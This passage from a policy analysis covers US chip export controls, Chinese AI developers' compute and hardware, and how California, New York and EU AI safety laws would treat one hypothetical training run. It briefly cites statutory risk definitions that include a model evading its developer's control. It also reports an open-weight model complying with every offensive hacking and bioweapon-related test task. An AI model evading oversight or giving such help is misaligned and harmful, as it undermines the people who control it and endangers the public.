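V4 also shows that the 2022 chip rule's limit on connection speed gave little protection. DeepSeek found that in the layers where V4's chips exchange the most data, the calculations take longer than the transfers, so a well-written program can run both at once without the transfers adding time. Each GB/s of connection speed is enough to support about 6.1 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek advised chipmakers that increasing connection speed beyond that ratio brings diminishing returns.

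The best public evidence on V4's chips comes from its published weights. In November 2026 Will DePue published a forensic study of them, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A developer begins training by filling a model with random numbers, and the way a chip divides this work among its processor cores affects which number goes where. A faint trace of these starting values remains after training. DePue searched for the chip layouts and random seeds that would reproduce the trace. V4-Pro matched Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, which have 152 cores, and the smaller V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, which have 148.

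The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the matches were far too strong to be chance. However, it identifies only the chip that created the starting values, so DePue is inferring that the same kind of chip did the training. The method can't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Renting them in a third country was still legal at the time, but receiving them in China would have required a licence, and nobody has reported one.

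Huawei's chips have played a smaller part. DeepSeek tested one of V4's main programs on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes using a Huawei cluster to post-train all of V4's weights, which means refining them after pretraining. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were struggling with the much more complex job of training them.

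### Moonshot and its rented chips

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, develops the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, and Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks. K3.1 Pro followed in October, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. DePue's analysis suggests that Moonshot changed chips at about the same time as DeepSeek:

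| Model | Weights published | Chip | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | H800 (disclosed) | 2,048 (disclosed) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | H800 (disclosed) | No estimate |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | H800 (disclosed) | No estimate |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate |

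For these estimates, DePue assumed that each run lasted two to three months and that the chips ran at 35 per cent of their maximum speed. The full ranges are 750 to 6,000 chips for V4-Pro and 1,000 to 8,000 for K3. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which is close to the number DeepSeek disclosed.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made a more specific accusation in July, writing that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He published no technical evidence, but the fingerprint that DePue later found in K3 is consistent with his claim about the chips.

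In November Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 Nvidia B300 servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If each server held the usual eight chips, the deal covered 256 chips, roughly a tenth of what K3 probably needed. Moonshot therefore had good reason to look for larger clusters abroad. It reportedly sought Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*) and also arranged to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia for $150 million. It dropped the Indonesian deal in the week that BIS announced its remote access rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

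That was a serious loss. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) puts the market rent for a B300 in November at a little over $7 an hour. At $7.50, $150 million would rent about 2,300 chips for a year, which is about the cluster size DePue estimates for K3.

People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. A rough calculation shows that the forecast is plausible. The new rule's limit for a data centre is equivalent to about 333 B200s. If training K3 took between 2,000 chips for two months and 3,000 chips for three months, the same work on 333 chips would take 12 to 27 months.

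Still, this forecast comes from anonymous sources and concerns a complete loss of access, which has not happened. Data centres can apply for licences to serve Moonshot, and the company might get more chips inside China or find a way to train with fewer.

### How much compute Chinese companies have

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because researchers count different things. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks chips through customs records and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts compute by owner instead, and estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That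 share had fallen over time.

Neither figure covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to include them. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's maximum 8-bit speed by that of an H100, and comes to about 2.8 million, or 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million:

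| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The import figures are the most reliable because they are based mostly on the sellers' financial reports. They include about 116,000 H800s and about 1.5 million H20s. DeepSeek used less than 2 per cent of that number of H800s to train V3. The H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although they run finished models very well. The figures exclude the H200s that reached China in the summer of 2026.

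ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate the number of smuggled and rented chips. It gave each uncertain number a plausible range, drew values from those ranges 200,000 times and calculated the spread of the totals. The result depends heavily on what is in the news. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

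A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement gives the figure some support, but ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within a factor of ten.

Rented chips are the largest item in the table, at over a third of the total. Chinese companies can probably use them for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending signals to China and back. During training, the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the data centre, so a delay of a fraction of a second in reporting progress to Beijing matters little. If Kratsios is right about Thailand, Moonshot has already done a large training run on rented chips. The remote access rule therefore matters for a large part of China's supply, including its newest chips.

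### Huawei's output and its limits

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in total performance is much larger, because Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. Epoch estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The practical difference is probably greater still, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of each chip idle.

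High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Epoch worked out Huawei's production by adding up the memory it could get:

| Huawei chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese-made memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign memory | 80,000 |

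About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory this year. Half use no high-bandwidth memory, which is why Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for processing prompts, where memory speed matters less. If Huawei can get only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Manufacturing is the other limit. SMIC, Huawei's foundry, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does, because it can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. The Ascend 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 square millimetres for the 950, which relies much more on SMIC. Huawei tries to compensate by linking hundreds of chips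 into one system, but Epoch estimates that its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

Huawei has produced more AI chips than American officials predicted. Epoch estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025, four times the maximum that the head of BIS had given Congress, and The Decoder reported that the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 shipped in China. Stockpiled foreign parts explain much of the gap between the prediction and the output, so the 2025 total is a poor measure of what Huawei can make without them.

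### The gap between the best models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares models on a general score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka measures the gap in days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before 3 December, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

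Other measurements give longer gaps, especially for dangerous skills:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General score, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General score, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own estimate for V4-Pro's reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

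Every row except DeepSeek's compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the leading open models in these comparisons were Chinese. The Epoch figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, where the best open model on cyberattack skills is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British institute AISI, found that the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

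The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident. Estimates of how the gap changed over time also conflict. That study puts the smallest gap in January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest one only a month earlier, when DeepSeek released V3. Raschka points out that all these figures understate the American lead if companies hold back stronger models.

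### Why the gap does not measure the controls

Measuring the controls' effect would require comparing today's gap with the gap that would exist without them. Amazon is a crude comparison. As an American company, it can buy any number of AI chips at home, but Raschka found that its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's model. A company's position therefore depends on more than its access to chips.

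Efficiency is part of the explanation. If the leading developers multiplied their training compute by four every year, a company with a tenth of their compute would be about 20 months behind from the difference in compute alone. The measured gaps are much shorter, so Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways. DeepSeek did so partly through the design of V3. The controls may have prompted some of this ingenuity, but American companies can adopt any method that DeepSeek publishes.

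Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, also narrows the gap, because it lets a follower benefit from compute that the leader paid for. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to build K3. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from its own design work, She Zongming reports in a Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). He argues that K3.1 Pro supports Moonshot's account, because it improved after American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. But DePue found that K3.1 Pro has the same starting values as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so it could have inherited anything K3 learned through distillation. One person told The Business Times that better defences were part of the reason Zhipu's next flagship model was late, which suggests that distillation did matter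 to Zhipu.

Old chip stocks and changing rules make the effect of the controls even harder to judge. Moonshot trained K2.5 on H800s and released it in January 2026, more than two years after Nvidia had to stop selling those chips to China. V3 is poor evidence about what happens when a country can't get advanced chips, because a very good team trained it on chips that the first version of the controls had allowed.

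Few researchers have tried to separate these influences. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* comes closest, by distinguishing training improvements that depend on large amounts of compute from those that don't. Citing V3, it concludes that even the most effective hardware controls could not completely halt progress in the countries they target. This is a modest claim, since controls can have a large effect without halting progress. The same study quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

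Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to use Nvidia chips in other countries, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. This suggests that the controls are holding them back, though it doesn't show by how many months.

The remote access rule may provide a better test. Moonshot released K2, K2.5 and K3 about six months apart, so at that pace its next major model would be due around January 2027. A long delay would be some evidence that the rule worked, though not conclusive evidence, because American developers strengthened their defences against distillation in the same few months.

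### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some supporters of the controls think they help AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer that they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Others defend the controls mainly on strategic grounds. Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping them because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes their real purpose as winning the competition over advanced AI.

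A buffer helps only if the companies that have it slow down or do more safety work, and the export rules require neither. In September and October 2026, as She notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship model after another while calling for a slowdown in frontier AI. They were competing with one another, so an American company that paused for three months would have fallen behind its American rivals long before Moonshot caught up.

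There is more support for the claim that controls limit who can build dangerous models, but they don't limit who can use them, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish their models' weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users.

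A delay is still useful. If a closed model can find a serious flaw in common software six months before any downloadable model can, the software's maker has six months to fix it. The controls could lengthen this period by slowing Chinese developers, which is probably their clearest benefit for safety.

This benefit is limited, however, because American developers also publish weights, and the controls do not stop them. Without any Chinese models, anyone could still download Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. Even a perfect chip ban would therefore currently extend the frontier's general lead over open models from about three months to about six.

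### Self-sufficiency, racing and agreement

Opponents argue that the controls make China more independent and the world less safe. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who has a financial stake in chip sales, has warned that China is only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim that McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo, who have no stake in Nvidia's sales, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that nobody could win an AI arms race and that the United States and China should cooperate.

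The evidence partly supports the argument about self-sufficiency. Chinese companies sold about 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to IDC figures in The Decoder, which credits both the American controls and Beijing's push for domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights. But Chinese chipmakers can hold a larger share of a restricted market and still not supply enough chips. Huawei will stay three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030, according to Epoch's figures. The controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers but denied them the memory and machines they need to serve those customers well. Opponents of the controls may turn out to be right in the 2030s, which would matter much more if the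 most dangerous systems arrive then than if they arrive sooner.

It is harder to say whether the controls intensify the race. They show Beijing that Washington wants to hold back China's AI industry, which gives it a good reason to spend more. But American developers feel the most pressure from China when a Chinese model comes close to theirs, as K3 did, and effective controls might relieve some of that pressure. Leaky controls give Beijing the same grievance and leave American developers with only a short lead.

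The worry about agreement has less evidence behind it but deserves more attention. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, links the accusations over K3's chips and distillation to rising tension between the two governments. An agreement to limit dangerous training runs would also require both sides to declare their large clusters, and a company with smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide them. If the median estimates are right, Chinese buyers hold smuggled chips equivalent to 450,000 to 660,000 H100s, and K3 may have needed only 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. Washington could offer an amnesty for declared chips as part of a deal, but it would then have to let China keep them.

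## What AI safety laws require of the same training run

Export controls affect whether a developer can get the chips for a large training run, while AI safety laws set duties that depend on the model, wherever the chips came from. Suppose three companies each train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. One is American and uses its own data centre in Texas, one is French and uses imported Nvidia chips in France, and one is Chinese and rents its chips in Malaysia. Each has annual revenue above $500 million and plans to offer its model worldwide.

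An H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run would need about 97,500 H100s for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for V3, that would cost about $420 million. At a steady pace, the run would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after three days and the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York after 30 days.

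### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The new law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

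A large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework explains how the company checks its models for dangerous abilities, what protections it adds, how it secures unreleased weights and whether it uses outside evaluators. It deals with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed in one of these ways:

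- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

When the company releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from models it uses internally. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

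The theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company that discovered a foreign government had copied its weights would therefore not have to tell California if no one was hurt, although the AI Diffusion Rule treated that kind of theft as a main danger.

SB 53 also sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable, and no official has to approve a model before release. A company can comply by writing an undemanding framework and sticking to it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, about 0.25 per cent of the rent for the invented run. Publicity probably influences companies more than the fine does, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees responsible for assessing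 these risks if they report a serious danger.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

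A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its models' risks. The office can fine the company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, and can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law.

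Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general had set up a dedicated unit to enforce the law and that developers could already register.

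Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The law requires large developers to have outsiders evaluate their safety work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California and New York considered such a requirement and dropped it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A company that offers one in the EU has to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

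The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. A company that has reserved 97,500 chips for 90 days can calculate its training compute in advance, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it considers the model dangerous.

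The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce any systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Companies that follow the code have five days to report stolen weights, whether or not anyone was hurt.

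CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models than any state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. They also carry larger penalties. The act gave the Commission power, from August 2026, to fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state officials.

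| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue test for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The three developers

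The American company needs no licence to buy chips at home and does not have to tell BIS what it will train. BIS has repealed its only control written for model weights, so the company can generally offer the finished model abroad unless the government sends it a special directive like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

Federal safety law does not require the company to test the model. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, also has testing agreements with five large developers, CSIS reports. The company's mandatory safety duties therefore come from the states and, if it offers the model in Europe, from the EU.

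The French company doesn't need an export licence either. BIS does not require one for sales of AI chips to France unless the buyer has a parent in China or another restricted country. American export law still applies to the chips after the sale, so the company would need a licence to resell them to a Chinese buyer, and its supplier might need one if the company rented a large share of them to Chinese customers. These rules do not depend on the company's own model.

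The developer's main safety duties come from the EU AI Act, and the European Commission could learn about the run before training began. If people used the finished model in New York, the RAISE Act would also apply, because it covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" there, even in part. California's SB 53 has no such clause, and a court might have to decide how far it binds a foreign company that offers its model in the state.

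The Chinese company faces the strictest export controls and, in practice, the weakest safety rules. Its 97,500 H100s would have a total processing performance of 1.54 billion, almost 130 times the level at which a supplier needs a licence to supply a data centre with Chinese customers. If a Malaysian company owned the data centre, its supplier would also need a licence because of the chips' destination. The supplier or the data centre would apply, not the company that trains the model. BIS could approve or refuse the licence regardless of how good that company's testing programme was, or whether it had one.

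Wherever the run took place, the three safety laws would apply only if the company offered its model in their territories or people used it there. If the company published the weights for anyone to download, the RAISE Act would, on its face, apply as soon as someone ran the model in New York. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, and a provider outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there.

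New York would have little power to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or bank account in the United States. BIS has more leverage, because the data centre's operator will want the next generation of Nvidia chips. If the company offered its model only inside China, it would have to follow only China's rules. These require many public AI services to undergo a security assessment and register, and are largely concerned with forbidden content.

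| Developer | Licence needed for the chips? | Main safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| American, in Texas | No | SB 53 and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act |
| French, at home | No | EU AI Act |
| Chinese, renting in Malaysia | Yes, for the supplier or data centre | EU AI Act and the RAISE Act, if people there can use the model |

### Federal moves against the state laws

The American company's binding duties at home come from state laws, so they could change if the federal government overrides those laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025, an executive order by President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" ones.

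A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on judges and on how much the states need the federal money. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these moves since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress can override these laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where Congress has done so.

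In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors, but Congress has not passed it. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national standards for incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits, with duties that vary by the size of the developer.

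A federal override could strengthen or weaken the rules, depending on what replaces the state laws. The FRONTIER Act's audits would go further than SB 53, and a national law would cover a developer with no connection to California or New York. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the company in Texas would have no binding safety law at home. Until Congress acts, the states may set the national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common rules of California, New York and Illinois wherever they operate.

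### The thresholds compared

BIS's limit for data centres with Chinese customers, 12,000,000 TPP, is a measure of capacity, while the safety laws count the total number of operations in a training run. To compare them, divide TPP by the bit length, which gives trillions of operations a second. At 16 bits:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At 40 per cent of maximum speed, with 86,400 seconds in a day:

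7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 86,400 = 2.6 × 10²² operations a day

This is the daily output of about 760 H100s. The table shows how long a data centre at the limit would need to reach each total, and how many H100s could reach it in 90 days.

| Total operations | Time at the BIS limit | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 1.1 years | 3,250 |
| 10²⁶ (California and New York) | 10.6 years | 32,500 |
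| 3 × 10²⁶ (the invented run) | 32 years | 97,500 |

The BIS limit is therefore far stricter than the American safety thresholds. A Chinese company could use a data centre just under the BIS limit for a decade without training a model large enough to fall under SB 53. But it could cross the European threshold in about 13 months, and its supplier would still not need a licence under the BIS rule.

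These times depend on the numerical precision the developer trains at. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one toward TPP, but the safety laws count each as one operation. If the developer could do all its training at 8 bits, the same chips would reach each threshold in half the time.

The Chinese models that have worried American officials used much less computation than the hypothetical run. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations before post-training, only 3 per cent below the European threshold. Post-training counts too, so it probably pushed the total over the threshold. The estimates of Kimi K3's cluster imply roughly 0.8 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Both models would have needed several times as much computation to come under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the two state laws probably don't cover the models that export controls are meant to hold back, even when Americans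 download them.

Critics of SB 1047 foresaw this kind of problem. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they argued that a threshold officials can't update may eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that efficient training has made dangerous. SB 53 only partly addresses this. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is a better safeguard, provided the Commission uses it.

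Distillation creates another gap. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the computation used in the original training run and later modifications. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, they do not mention the computation behind a larger model that supplied training data. A company could therefore pass on many of a frontier model's abilities to a model that falls well below the threshold.

### Why the two kinds of law stay apart

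Through ECRA, Congress authorised BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers abroad for reasons of national security and foreign policy. When the company in Texas trains a model on chips it bought in Texas, nothing crosses a border, so BIS has no ordinary export licence in which to include a testing requirement. The safety laws instead address risk to the public, so a developer's duties begin when it trains a model or offers it to people, even if it does both in one city.

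Export law mostly binds whoever ships or transfers the chips, and in the Malaysian case that party may know little about the model. The safety laws instead bind the developer, who can test the model but may have no say in where the chips came from.

The agencies have different expertise and few formal links. California's incident reports go to an office that also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's will go to its financial regulator. Both states may pass reports on to the federal government, but their laws do not oblige BIS to consider them when it reviews a licence application. A developer could report a serious loss of control to California while BIS, unaware of the report, reviewed a chip order from the developer's foreign subsidiary.

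How a rule is made may matter as much as its purpose. ECRA exempts BIS from ordinary rulemaking, so BIS did not have to analyse the H200 rule's effect on small businesses, a duty that applies only when an agency must first publish a proposal. The state safety laws went through legislatures, where companies could argue against each clause. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The later bills omitted that requirement, and CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals failed while milder ones close to industry practice became law.

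BIS can impose a strict rule quickly, while safety rules tend to lose their most demanding parts before they are enacted. But the next administration can drop a BIS rule just as quickly, as happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. SB 53 has so far stayed in force under a hostile federal administration, partly because a state legislature passed it.

Export controls and AI safety laws differ most in their remedies. BIS can stop a run before it starts by refusing to license the chips. If a seller sent 97,500 H100s to China without a licence at $25,000 each, the maximum civil penalty would be twice the value of the sale, or about $4.9 billion, and individuals could go to prison. Under California's SB 53, a developer that broke its own safety framework would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and the state could not seize the chips or order the company to delete the model.

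Export controls and AI safety laws overlap on the security of model weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have set detailed standards for storing them. Preventing theft addresses both the exporter's concern about rivals and the public's concern about misuse.

### The reporting proposal of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once tried to collect safety information directly from American developers. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it proposed regular reports on large training runs and computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had required the Commerce Department to collect this information.

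*BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that BIS relied on the Defense Production Act as its legal basis, a 1950 statute that lets the government gather information about industries that matter for defence. Because BIS used this statute rather than ECRA, it could question American companies about work that never left the country.

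A company would have had to file quarterly reports if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. It would also have had to report any cluster with a maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. The hypothetical American company's cluster would have been just below that speed, but its training run would have used three times as many operations as the reporting threshold.

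According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession*, the reports would have covered the company's development work, its cybersecurity and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. BIS could then have asked follow-up questions. The agency would have seen both where advanced chips were going and what the largest American models could do.

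The proposal would have required companies to report their test results, but not to run any particular test or to delay a release if the results were bad. The French and Chinese companies in the example would not have had to report, because the duty would have applied only to people and companies in the United States.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected to computing thresholds. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, as DeepSeek's models show. A compute threshold is easier to defend as a trigger for a report than for a ban, since reporting a harmless model is a small burden for a large developer.

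BIS had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty never took effect. The revocation withdrew the instruction behind the proposal, and the new administration wanted fewer rules for developers. The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could propose a similar rule as long as Congress keeps that statute in force.

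BIS put the reporting proposal out for comment before making it binding, which it had not done with its chip rules, and the comment process began just four months before a change of government. A faster process might have produced some reports, but it probably would not have saved the rule, because the new administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which was already final.

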